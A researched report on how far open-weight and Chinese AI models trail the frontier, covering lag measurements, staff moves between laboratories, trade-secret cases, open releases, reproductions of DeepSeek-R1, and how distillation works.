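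| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general index, 3 December 2026 | 93 days (64 at release) |
| Raschka | Ergo, general index, 3 December 2026 | 177 days (175 at release) |
| Epoch AI | best open-weight model, general index, average for January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 under a stricter rule) |
| Mozilla | length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
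| Barry | GLM-5.3, cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Fasano and colleagues | GLM-5.3, building complete cyberattacks | within 5 months |
| Ahmed | Chinese models, possible future gap | up to 9 months |

The measured lag depends as much on the choice of follower as on anything else. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon's Ergo were 84 days apart on the same index on the same day. Amazon, an American company that can buy chips more freely, was further behind. It may have started later or spent less, but its lag shows that nationality and access to chips don't by themselves determine the order.

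Followers also include developers of closed models. By Epoch AI's scores, Meta's closed model Muse Spark, released on 8 April 2026, was about level with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released 62 days earlier. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, the strongest open-weight model that month, was about five months behind by Raschka's rule. Studies that compare only open and closed models miss followers like Meta, so they may make the spread of know-how look slower than it is.

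### How the measure goes wrong

Followers can train their models to do well on public tests, which can make their lag look shorter than it is. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models trail by four to six months on public benchmarks but by eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions outsiders cannot see. Epoch AI also reports that open-weight models do relatively badly on private tests, and suspects that their developers work harder at raising public scores. The comparison rests on only about 110 results, and private tests may differ from public ones in other ways, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The longer lag on private tests is consistent with another result in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, which few developers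 are likely to have prepared for.

The lag behind frontier models can disappear on one benchmark and remain on others. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3 beat Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding software flaws, but did worse than Western models on other security and coding tests.

Leaders also keep their best models private. Epoch AI and Raschka both warn that private models may have reached a given score before any public one did. Gopher is the clearest example, since for a year nobody outside DeepMind could have included it in a comparison. Anthropic at first offered Mythos Preview only to selected organisations that defend computer systems. If leaders hold models back for longer, the measured lag will shrink even if followers do not improve.

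Distillation also shortens the measured lag, because it can raise a follower's scores without giving the follower the skill to produce such a model without distillation. Few developers say how much of their progress comes from distillation, so this information is usually missing from the record.

The last problem is that these measurements leave out failures. *How far behind is open-source AI?* tracks 324 open-weight models and finds that only 23 beat every open model before them, so the lag of "the best open-weight model" reflects only those 23. Counting only the best models can also create a misleading trend. Suppose ten laboratories each have some chance of getting close to the frontier in a given quarter. If ten more laboratories of the same quality join them, the best result will usually be closer to the frontier, even though no laboratory has learned anything new. Zhipu AI, Moonshot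 AI and DeepSeek-AI now all release strong models, so part of any recent improvement could come from the larger number of attempts.

Abandoned projects are even harder to count. Cottier learned of two other attempts to replicate GPT-3 only by asking a co-founder of EleutherAI, and neither had succeeded.

### Has the lag changed since 2020?

The lag has shrunk a great deal since 2020, but it has stayed roughly the same since early 2025. The first deliberate copy of GPT-3 took 23 months, and by 2026 the best open-weight models were usually three to seven months behind. Zhipu AI followed a similar course. It supplied the chips for GLM-130B, which matched GPT-3 after 26 months. Four years later, its own GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

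The indexes disagree about 2024, so the fall in the lag is hard to date precisely. Raschka puts Llama 3.1, which Meta released that July, level with OpenAI's GPT-4o, released 71 days earlier on 13 May. The research firm SemiAnalysis, using an average of four tests, finds that Llama 3.1 had only just caught up with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, and that no open model matched GPT-4o until DeepSeek V3 in December, seven months after GPT-4o's release. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts V3 nearly ten months behind, level with Claude 3 Opus. Any trend that starts from just one of these figures is therefore uncertain.

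The evidence since 2025 is mixed too:

- Epoch AI measured an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025, so its four months for early 2026 is a slight increase.
- The comparison of 17 benchmarks finds that the gap was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025.
- AISI's cybersecurity gap has narrowed from between six and ten months through most of 2025.
- Raschka's figures at release are 130 days for R1, 95 for Kimi K3 in July 2026 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, but 175 for Ergo in December.

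News reports of a rapidly closing gap often measure it by difference in score rather than in months. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence put Chinese models 6 percent behind in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3 percent in October. The percentage depends on the scale used, and on Raschka's index Kimi K3.1 Pro was 8 percent behind Fable 5.2 in December. None of these percentages measures how long it would take to close the gap.

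The gap in ability can also widen while the lag in months stays the same. By Mozilla's formula, a follower 4.4 months behind can handle tasks about 57 percent as long as the leader's when the leaders' horizons double every 5.5 months. If they doubled every four months, the figure would be about 47 percent.

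## What happens when staff move between laboratories

If followers lag partly because they lack tacit knowledge, a laboratory that recruits staff from a leader should catch up faster than one that has the same money, chips and papers but does not. In the laser study, contact with another person helped only if that person had built a working laser. By analogy, hiring people who have worked on frontier training runs should help more than hiring a famous researcher who never has.

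Nobody has tested the effect of staff moves by comparing two otherwise identical laboratories. The closest evidence comes from companies founded by people who left a leading laboratory, a rich company that rebuilt its research team, and a Chinese laboratory that got close to the frontier with hardly any staff from the leading American laboratories.

### Laboratories founded by people who left others

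Anthropic is the best-known spin-off. Its founders left OpenAI and started the company in early 2021. They included Tom Brown, the lead author of the GPT-3 paper, and Jared Kaplan. The company trained a first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and held it back until March 2023. Elon Musk started xAI in 2023 with researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Google and Microsoft.

The table gives the time each laboratory took to produce a model close to the best public ones at the time. "Close" is a loose standard, and developers reported some of the scores used to judge it themselves. The table includes DeepSeek-AI for comparison because it isn't a spin-off from a leading laboratory.

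| Laboratory | Started | Where the founders had worked | First model near the frontier | Months taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | early 2021 | OpenAI | Claude, trained spring 2022, released March 2023 | about 15 to train, 26 to release |
| Inflection AI | March 2022 | DeepMind, LinkedIn | Inflection-2.5, March 2024 | 24 |
| xAI | March 2023 | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Google, Microsoft | Grok-2, August 2024 | 17 |
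| Mistral AI | April 2023 | Meta, Google DeepMind | Mistral Large, February 2024 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-AI | July 2023 | a Chinese hedge fund | V3, December 2024 | 17 |
| Reflection AI | early 2024 | Google DeepMind | none by October 2026 | more than 30 |

DeepSeek-AI took as long as xAI, so the table shows no clear advantage for founders from leading laboratories. But the starting dates are a poor measure of when the work began. DeepSeek-AI's parent company had used machine learning for years and already owned thousands of suitable chips. Reflection AI first built coding tools and turned to large open-weight models only in late 2025. It released its first, Beam, in October 2026. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, judged Beam relevant but weaker than the open model that Meta released the same week.

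Experienced founders also ran out of money. Microsoft hired Inflection AI's chief executive and most of its staff twelve days after the company announced Inflection-2.5. Adept, whose founders included two inventors of the transformer, gave up training its own large models in 2024, and Amazon hired much of its team. Adept said that continuing would have taken a lot of fundraising effort. These teams had the know-how but could not pay for the compute, which fits Cottier's ranking of the obstacles to copying GPT-3.

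xAI had both veterans and an enormous number of chips, and it still didn't stay level with the leaders. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes the frontier as largely a contest between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Lambert also puts xAI in the second tier, though he puts Google's Gemini there too. Hiring experienced people may get a laboratory to the frontier quickly without keeping it there, especially if some of them leave again.

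OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, less than two years after Anthropic's founders left, and it was the strongest public model when it came out. Their departure should have set OpenAI back badly if only a few people had held its know-how, so enough of the skill must have stayed with colleagues or in the company's code and records. A large laboratory can apparently pass on the ability to train a frontier model when an experienced group leaves, and still keep that ability itself.

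### Meta before and after its hiring spree

Meta comes closer to a controlled test because it changed the people in charge while its budget and access to chips stayed roughly comparable.

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, a family of open-weight models that disappointed many developers. On LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers without knowing which model wrote them, a version that Meta had tuned for conversation ranked second, but the version that developers could download ranked 32nd. Meta also postponed Behemoth, a much larger model it had announced. A shortage of chips can't explain these problems, because Meta had trained Llama 4 on a cluster of more than 100,000 advanced chips.

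One explanation is that Meta lost skill when it lost staff. Eleven of the first Llama paper's 14 authors had left by May 2025, several of them for Mistral AI. But Llama 3.1 came out after some of the departures and was only 71 days behind the frontier on Raschka's index, so the remaining team could evidently still train a strong model. The other explanation is that the frontier moved towards reasoning models and mixture-of-experts designs, with which Meta had less practice.

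That summer Meta paid about $14 billion for 49 percent of the data company Scale AI, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, joined Meta to lead a new group called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta also recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT at OpenAI, became the group's chief scientist. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

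The new group released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. According to Fortune (2026), the group had spent nine months rebuilding its training methods from scratch, including the model design, optimiser and data selection. Meta reported that it could match the ability of Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. The Decoder reported that Artificial Analysis thought Muse Spark had closed the gap to the frontier in a single release. The model was weaker at longer office tasks, scoring 1,427 on one test, against 1,648 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 1,676 for GPT-5.4.

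In September, Meta claimed to have caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI (Wheatley 2026, *Meta says it has caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI*). The claim became easier to believe on 12 October, when Meta announced new models in *Muse Wonder* (2026). Lambert judged that on traditional benchmarks they were behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and similar to the best from OpenAI and Google.

| | April 2025 | April 2026 | October 2026 |
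|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick | Muse Spark | Muse Wonder |
| Team | Meta's existing Llama group | new group, about nine months old | the same group, about 15 months old |
| Compute | cluster of more than 100,000 chips | less than a tenth of the compute for the same ability as Maverick | a data centre that draws about a gigawatt |
| Standing | weak reception; released version 32nd on LMArena | level with a rival model released 62 days earlier | behind Opus 5.5, similar to GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon |

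The efficiency figure is the most useful evidence because it compares what Meta could do with the same amount of compute. Using more chips for the final run would not improve the figure, although having more chips would have allowed more trial runs. The figure probably overstates what the new staff contributed, because Maverick was a weak model for the compute it used, and beating it by a factor of ten is easier than beating a good model by that much. Other laboratories, including DeepSeek-AI, also found better methods during that year and published some of them.

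The transfer of skill also can't have taken longer than the nine months. In Epoch AI's illustration, a new training run takes about three months, which would leave roughly six for assembling the team, rewriting the software and running trials. Six months is short compared with Livermore's two and a half years. But Meta started with many of its own engineers, a huge stock of chips and its earlier code, so a company without them would probably need longer.

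Meta changed more than its staff. Fortune describes a second unit, under the executive Maher Saba, whose job is to build a "data engine" for improving the models, and by October the company had a new data centre. Fried (2026), in *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*, calls the new models a test of Meta's spending on both researchers and computing. Outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed to Muse Wonder. There is a better case that the researchers made the difference for Muse Spark, because before they arrived Meta had plenty of chips but a much worse model.

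### DeepSeek-AI's researchers

DeepSeek-AI is the main counterexample to the idea that catching up requires staff from the leading American laboratories. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, studied at Zhejiang University and focused his recruiting on people trained in China.

Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, traced the careers of the people who wrote DeepSeek's first five papers. They started with 223 names, found records for 211 in OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research publications, and found past or present employers or universities for 201.

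- 111 of the 201, or 55 percent, had only ever had ties to Chinese institutions.
- 197 had been at a Chinese institution at some point.
- 49, or 24 percent, had at some point had a tie to an American one. Of these, 31 had it for a single year, nine for two to four years, and nine for five years or more.
- Of the 31 people who worked on all five papers, Zegart and Johnston could trace 28. Half had spent time outside China, and eight had American ties.

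Most of the American institutions on the list are universities and hospitals. Google appears once, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear. A researcher can learn a good deal about machine learning in a year at a Californian university, but little about keeping thousands of chips working through a training run, because few universities can afford to practise this. So the figure of 49 is a poor measure of how much frontier know-how reached DeepSeek-AI from the United States.

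The counts have errors too. Augustyn (2026), in *Significant errors in author information*, reported that OpenAlex had merged one researcher's record with that of at least one other person, who worked in biomedicine. Such mergers are more likely where many people share a name, as they do in romanised Chinese. Zegart and Johnston's list includes Boston Children's Hospital, the drug company Pfizer and a cancer centre in Texas, which are unlikely employers for a language-model engineer and may come from false mergers. A false merger can add an American tie to somebody's record but can't remove one, so the true number is probably below 49. OpenAlex can also undercount, because it records where people published and would miss anyone who worked at a secretive company and published nothing.

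The V3 paper lists 148 authors in research and engineering, 30 in data labelling and 17 in business and compliance. Percentages based on the full author list therefore describe the company's staff better than they describe the people who ran the training.

With those reservations, the evidence suggests that DeepSeek-AI developed most of its skill in-house. In three papers published within a year, it reported training a model of 67 billion weights on about 2 trillion tokens, one of 236 billion on 8.1 trillion, and V3, with 671 billion weights, on 14.8 trillion. It reported no rollbacks in the V3 run, compared with 40 for the K2 Team's largest model. DeepSeek-AI's authors were also experienced researchers by academic standards. Their median citation count was 249, against 338 for the researchers listed on OpenAI's o1 report, and their median h-index, which measures how consistently a researcher's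 papers attract citations, was slightly higher.

DeepSeek-AI is evidence against the claim that a follower can't reach the frontier without hiring from laboratories already there. It doesn't refute the weaker claim that tacit knowledge slows followers down, since people can also learn such know-how afresh, and a team with money, chips and published designs seems to have done so within about 18 months.

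### Returning, staying and moving within China

A June 2026 update from the Hoover Institution added two papers, raising the number of authors to 356, but the pattern hardly changed. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 (53.5 percent) had worked and studied only in China. Eighty had some American tie, and they were the most cited group. Among authors who had moved between countries, 70.3 percent ended up in China. Thirteen had spent five years or more in the United States and most had gone back, so a long stay didn't make people more likely to remain.

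Everyone in the sample behind the 70 percent had written a paper for DeepSeek-AI, a company based in China, so most were bound to live there. The sample leaves out researchers who stayed in America and went to work for OpenAI or Meta, such as Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta's new group, who earned his first degree at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Measuring how many Chinese researchers return would require following everyone who left, including those who never joined a Chinese laboratory.

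Researchers who return from a frontier laboratory bring recent experience that no student returning from a university could have. In 2025 ByteDance hired Wu Yonghui, a senior researcher at Google DeepMind, to lead its work on basic models, and Tencent hired Yao Shunyu from OpenAI. A handful of such people could matter more than dozens of authors who spent a year at an American university, yet they would barely appear in statistics on affiliations.

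Staff at Chinese AI laboratories change employers often. Lin (2026), in *Forged in a Knife Fight*, writes that the country's whole frontier industry lies within a two-hour flight, and that companies from ByteDance to Tencent have recruited rivals' researchers, sometimes for millions. Lin considers this wasteful because firms poach established people instead of training new ones. These moves also spread know-how efficiently. Luo Fuli, one of the 31 people who worked on all of DeepSeek-AI's first five papers, later moved to the electronics company Xiaomi to lead its model team.

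The results are consistent with that. Gul counts dozens of Chinese companies that train competitive models, including Xiaomi, which released its first in 2025, and the food-delivery company Meituan. Meituan trained LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips and released it in June 2026. It was soon among the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose between models. Popularity on OpenRouter depends partly on price, so it is weak evidence of quality. But companies with no history in the field couldn't train models of this size if the necessary skill were confined to a few laboratories.

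Job postings can also suggest which skills a laboratory lacks. An employer that advertises for someone who has already managed a run on thousands of chips probably has too few such people, whereas one that wants recent graduates may believe it can teach them. Analysts have started to read Chinese postings this way, and Lambert (2026) discusses them with Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI in *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness*. But postings can't measure how long a shortage of skills delays a laboratory. They don't show whether anyone suitable applied, and a company that poaches a rival's whole team has no need to advertise.

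### What the courts have dealt with

Trade-secret cases are the most detailed public records of what departing staff took with them. The table gives the status of three cases as of early December 2026.

| Case | What the accuser says moved | Files or skill? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States v. Linwei Ding | more than 1,000 Google files on chips and training infrastructure | files | trade-secret convictions stand; Ding is appealing |
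| xAI v. OpenAI | staff, source code and training methods | both | dismissed for good in June 2026 |
| xAI v. Xuechen Li | files about xAI's model, Grok | files | separate suit, which the June ruling did not decide |

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and May 2023, he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). A later indictment put the number above 1,000. The files covered Google's chips, the network connecting them, and the software that makes thousands of them work together. While still at Google, he received an offer to become chief technology officer of one Chinese company, and he founded another, Zhisuan, which planned to copy and improve Google's training platform for use in China.

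A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, but upheld the trade-secret counts (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervision, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). The US State Department has since sanctioned Ding's business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer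 Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

Ding's trial was about documents, and the court didn't have to decide whether anybody could have built a working system from them, which is the question that matters for tacit knowledge. Much of the material described tools that Google made for its own machines, so a buyer would have needed engineers able to adapt them to other chips. Ding had worked on Google's systems and might have supplied some of that skill, though it can't be measured in pages as the documents can.

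xAI's suit against OpenAI came closer to the subject of skill. The company accused OpenAI of poaching its employees and encouraging them to take confidential information. In February 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint, writing that it did not "point to any misconduct by OpenAI" and pointed instead to eight employees who had left for OpenAI at around the same time. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) reported that she allowed xAI to try again.

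xAI lost its trade secrets suit against OpenAI for good in June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports the judge's reasoning that asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft. The complaint partly concerned Xuechen Li, an engineer whom xAI had separately accused of copying files before he could join OpenAI. OpenAI said that he never worked there and that it had none of xAI's secrets, according to Konduparty (2026). The judge found no evidence that OpenAI had induced him to reveal any.

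In practice, an engineer who changes jobs may take everything they have learned from experience, and the new employer may ask about it, as long as nobody copies files or hands over particular secrets. Court records therefore overstate the role of files. A company's logs show when someone uploads a document, but nothing records an engineer's sense of when to give up on a failing run.

### Skill, secrets, chips and pay

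New staff bring secrets as well as tacit knowledge, even if they carry no documents. Meta's later progress helps to tell the two apart, because secrets lose their value over time, unlike judgement. By October 2026 its recruits' inside knowledge of their old employers was more than a year old, yet Meta was closer to the frontier than it had been in April. This suggests that the recruits' judgement helped more than the secrets they brought, though the new data centre could account for some of the improvement.

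The same distinction applies to DeepSeek-AI. Its staff had few opportunities to learn American companies' secrets directly, so either the secrets mattered less than their owners thought or the company found equivalents itself. It may also have learned some of them from published papers and the answers of American models.

Rich companies usually buy chips and hire people in the same year, so comparing rich and poor laboratories doesn't show which made the difference. Meta is informative mainly because it had the chips first. xAI acquired both together, so its fast start could be due to either. A better test would be a company that hired a team of veterans but had only modest compute. Inflection AI and Adept roughly fit that description, and neither remained an independent developer of frontier models, which suggests that veterans can't make up for a large shortage of chips.

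High pay is weaker evidence than it looks, because it shows only what employers believe, and they may be wrong or may want something other than skill. A company might pay a famous researcher to attract others, to learn a rival's plans, or to keep that person away from competitors. Even an employer who is right about skill may be paying for a small advantage. Suppose a company spends $50 billion a year on chips and data centres, and one researcher's judgement makes that spending 1 percent more productive. That improvement is worth $500 million a year, so a $100 million offer would be a bargain, even though a rival without that researcher would fall behind by only a few days.

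## What open releases and distillation pass on

Only a few rich companies can hire away a leading laboratory's engineers, so other followers have to learn from what those laboratories publish and from the answers their models give customers. Some open laboratories publish nearly everything they produce while training a model, while closed companies sell access to their models and publish little.

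### What each kind of release teaches

The table ranks releases by how much they help a follower train models, starting with the least helpful. Each row assumes that the follower already has everything in the rows above it.

| Release | What the follower can now do | What it still can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs (the model's answers) | train its own model to imitate them | find out how the developer made a model that answers like this |
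| Weights | run and adapt the model, and generate as many answers as it likes | train a similar model from scratch |
| Technical report | copy the design and skip some dead ends | fill in the settings and failures that the report omits |
| Training code | carry out the same steps without writing the software | be sure that the code runs well on different machines |
| Training data | repeat the run | choose a good mixture for a much larger model |
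| Intermediate checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) | compare its own run with the original at the same stage | tell why the original engineers stepped in |
| Logs | see what went wrong and what the engineers tried | get practice at making such decisions itself |

Weights teach little about how to train a model because they contain almost no record of the process. Anyone who downloads them can see the model's architecture, but not the learning rate, the data mixture or the experiments that failed. A recipe without weights can teach more. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gives the recipes and test results for 48 training runs whose weights were not cleared for release. To use these models, an outsider has to train them again, and can then compare the results with the published ones.

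Intermediate checkpoints help a team judge its own progress. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) studies the order in which models acquire abilities, using four families of open models and about 20 checkpoints from the first trillion tokens of each model's training. A follower could use results like these to check whether its own model is learning something unusually late.

The ranking would differ for an experienced laboratory. By Cottier's estimates, GPT-3's training code would have helped EleutherAI much more than Meta, whose engineers could write most of it themselves. The technical report, which described the design that had worked at that scale, was probably more useful to Meta than the code.

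Most developers who release weights publish little about training beyond a technical report. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked 41 releases against 24 requirements for disclosing how a developer pretrained a model. The 27 open-weight releases met about five requirements on average, and the 14 fully open ones, which include code and data, met about 16. None of the 27 came with training code or with data that an outsider could replicate. DeepSeek-AI's early models met six requirements and its latest in the sample met three. The score doesn't measure how useful a release is, though. For example, DeepSeek-AI published its remedies for sudden jumps in the loss, which could save another developer weeks.

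### Copies of DeepSeek-R1

Collins found nobody who had built a working laser from written sources alone. The nearest equivalent in AI is DeepSeek-AI's R1, because many groups tried to copy it at the same time. The company's paper named the reinforcement-learning algorithm and described how simple rules scored the model's answers. But according to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek-AI did not release the training data or the settings for the later stages of training.

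Many groups began by copying the small models that DeepSeek-AI had also published, which were easier to reproduce than R1 itself. DeepSeek-AI made them by training existing models, such as Alibaba's Qwen, on answers that R1 had written. Anyone could do the same, since R1 was free to download. *Open R1* (2025), a Hugging Face project, planned to copy these small models first. It would then repeat the reinforcement learning behind R1-Zero, an experimental version of R1 that had no worked examples to imitate, and finally take a model through every stage from pretrained base to finished reasoning model.

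On 26 May 2025, four months after R1 came out, the project announced that it had finished the first step. It had trained a model of 7 billion weights on 350,000 of R1's answers, and that model reasoned about as well as DeepSeek-AI's model of the same size. The other two steps were still plans.

The table shows how close several copies came to the original models on AIME 2024, a competition of 30 hard mathematics problems for American school students. Zhang and colleagues collected most of the scores.

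| Model | Weights | Learned from | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 671 billion | reinforcement learning and worked examples | 79.8% |
| DeepSeek-AI's small model | 32 billion | 800,000 examples | 72.6% |
| AM | 32 billion | 1.4 million examples | 72.7% |
| AM | 72 billion | 1.4 million examples | 76.5% |
| Light-R1 | 32 billion | about 79,000 examples | 73.0% |
| LIMO | 32 billion | 817 examples | 57.1% |
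| DeepSeek-AI's small model | 7 billion | 800,000 examples | 55.5% |
| Best copy of R1-Zero's method by April 2025 | 7 billion | reinforcement learning alone | 43.3% |

AM and Light-R1 matched DeepSeek-AI's model of the same size, Light-R1 with about a tenth of the examples. The small differences between their scores aren't meaningful, because one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. Hugging Face also warns in *OpenR1-Distill-7B* that scores on such a short test vary a lot between repeated runs. LIMO's developers weren't trying to copy R1, but their result shows that a small amount of data can produce some of the same ability.

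The groups that tried to repeat the reinforcement learning did worse. The 43.3 percent comes from a comparison in *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025). A model that imitated R1's answers scored 12 points higher than the best model of the same size that had to learn to reason on its own. These were early attempts by small groups, so the difference may have shrunk since.

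These copies don't settle Collins's question, because their developers had more than written sources. Most had R1 to produce examples, and they started from models that Alibaba had pretrained. The largest copy in the table has about a ninth of R1's weights. The reproductions are good evidence that keeping the data for one stage secret gives little protection once the model is public, but weak evidence about whether those groups could have trained R1.

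### Fully open models and the missing test

Fully open projects, including OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI, Marin, and the K2 Team's models, do carry out the whole sequence. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a newer example, a model with 16 billion weights that uses 2.8 billion of them for each token. Its developers trained it from scratch on AMD chips, while most published recipes are written for Nvidia's. They released checkpoints from every major stage, along with the data mixtures and code.

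Published scores rarely show how far fully open models are from the frontier, because their developers compare them mainly with models of similar size. Instella-MoE matches or beats other open models that use about as many weights per token. Epoch AI notes that Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Results like these show that a recipe is efficient, but a far larger model can still be much better. Fully open models are also open-weight, so they can't be closer to the frontier than the best open-weight model, which is usually three to seven months behind.

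Compute gives a rough idea of the difference in scale. Engineers estimate the compute of a pretraining run with this rule of thumb:

*C* ≈ 6 · *N* · *T*

*N* is the number of weights the model uses for each token and *T* is the number of tokens it reads in training. The 6 comes from about two operations per weight to make a prediction and about four to work out how to correct the weights. Marin's 32-billion-weight model read 6.4 trillion tokens, which gives about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations. The main training stage of the largest K2-Horizon model used about 2.1 × 10²⁴. Epoch AI estimates 4 × 10²⁴ for R1 and guesses 4 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's o1, which came out in 2024. If that guess is right, the largest of these fully open models used about a twentieth of the compute of a two-year-old model.

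These projects aren't a pure test of written knowledge either, because their teams had trained models before. Islam and Zaman's sample includes three generations of OLMo and two each of K2 and Marin. Marin's engineers also had advice from a researcher who had worked on OLMo, and even EleutherAI's small team had practised on smaller models.

This is hard to avoid, because whoever pays for the chips wants evidence that the team can use them. A group with no experience usually can't get enough compute for a large run, and it gains experience as it works its way up through smaller runs. Experienced people may not need the documents. Epoch AI heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's unpublished reasoning method about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1. The story is unconfirmed, but Epoch AI finds it plausible.

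A case from biology comes a little closer. In late 2020 DeepMind showed that its program AlphaFold 2 could predict the shapes of proteins very accurately, but described the design only in outline. Within seven months an academic team had built RoseTTAFold, which scored about 80 percent on a measure of accuracy where AlphaFold 2 had scored 90. The team knew something of the architecture but not the details or the training methods. It was also one of the most experienced groups in the world at predicting protein shapes, so it had the background to guess at what DeepMind had left out.

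An AI laboratory could run the missing test, much like the Pentagon's experiment with three novice bomb designers. It could give a few good programmers who have never trained a large model the complete K2-Horizon or Marin release and enough chips to repeat the run, and forbid them to ask anyone for help. The time they took and the number of failed runs would directly measure what the documents leave out.

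### How distillation works

A follower can distill a model without any of the developer's documents. In the original form of distillation, a small model learns to match the probabilities that a larger one assigns to every possible next word. Companies that sell access to their models don't reveal those probabilities, so a follower trains on the text the models produce instead.

Suppose a follower wants its model to do better at physics. It goes through these steps:

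1. Engineers collect questions. Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, writes in *How distillation is used today* that good questions are often the hardest thing to get.
2. A stronger model, the teacher, answers them. Answers are much more useful when they include the reasoning, which companies now often hide for this reason.
3. The engineers remove bad answers. A program can check a sum or run a piece of code, and another model can judge the rest. One group that switched from fixed rules to a model as judge kept 73 percent of its mathematics answers instead of 25 percent.
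4. The follower trains its own model, the student, to predict the remaining answers word by word.

In the last step, the software adjusts the student's weights *θ* to make this number as small as possible:

*L*(*θ*) = −(1/*n*) · Σ log *p*(*c* | *q*)

Here *q* is a question, *c* is the teacher's answer, *p* is the probability that the student gives to that answer, and the sum runs over all *n* examples. The student improves only by making the teacher's answers more likely, so it picks up the teacher's habits along with its abilities. Lambert thinks this is why some Chinese models say they are Claude.

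Distillation uses far less text than pretraining. Epoch AI calculates that DeepSeek-AI's 800,000 examples came to about 4 billion tokens, compared with 15.1 trillion in the main pretraining stage of the largest K2-Horizon model. The smaller amount is enough only because the student is already pretrained, and the student's size still limits what it can learn. The distilled R1 model with 32 billion weights scored 72.6 percent on AIME, while the one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 percent.

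The teacher model's answers don't show how its developers chose their data, kept the training run stable or noticed that a reward was misleading. A follower that distils a model is like the British laboratory that bought a TEA laser after failing to build one. The laboratory then had a working laser but still didn't know why its own attempt had failed.

A distilled student also needs much more work before it is competitive. Reinforcement learning needs the model's own attempts, which another model's answers can't replace. Producing those attempts takes most of this stage's compute, as Lambert explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. A laboratory also has to solve other problems itself, such as building varied tasks and stopping the model from cheating on them, which a developer at the American company Zyphra lists in *Distillation Ain't What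 It Used To Be* (2026). R1-Zero shows that a well-equipped laboratory can do without a teacher, although Zyphra's developer describes that route as less efficient.

### The accusation against six Chinese companies

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek-AI, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In June it attributed another 28.8 million exchanges to people affiliated with Alibaba, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by the American think tank SCSP. The counts are Anthropic's own.

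On 8 September, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency also accused those four companies, along with StepFun and Zhipu AI, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies said such campaigns were "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy (CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*). They alleged that Moonshot AI had used 18 American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5. They also criticized DeepSeek-AI's figure of $5.6 million for training V3, saying it left out the cost of distilled data (The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*).

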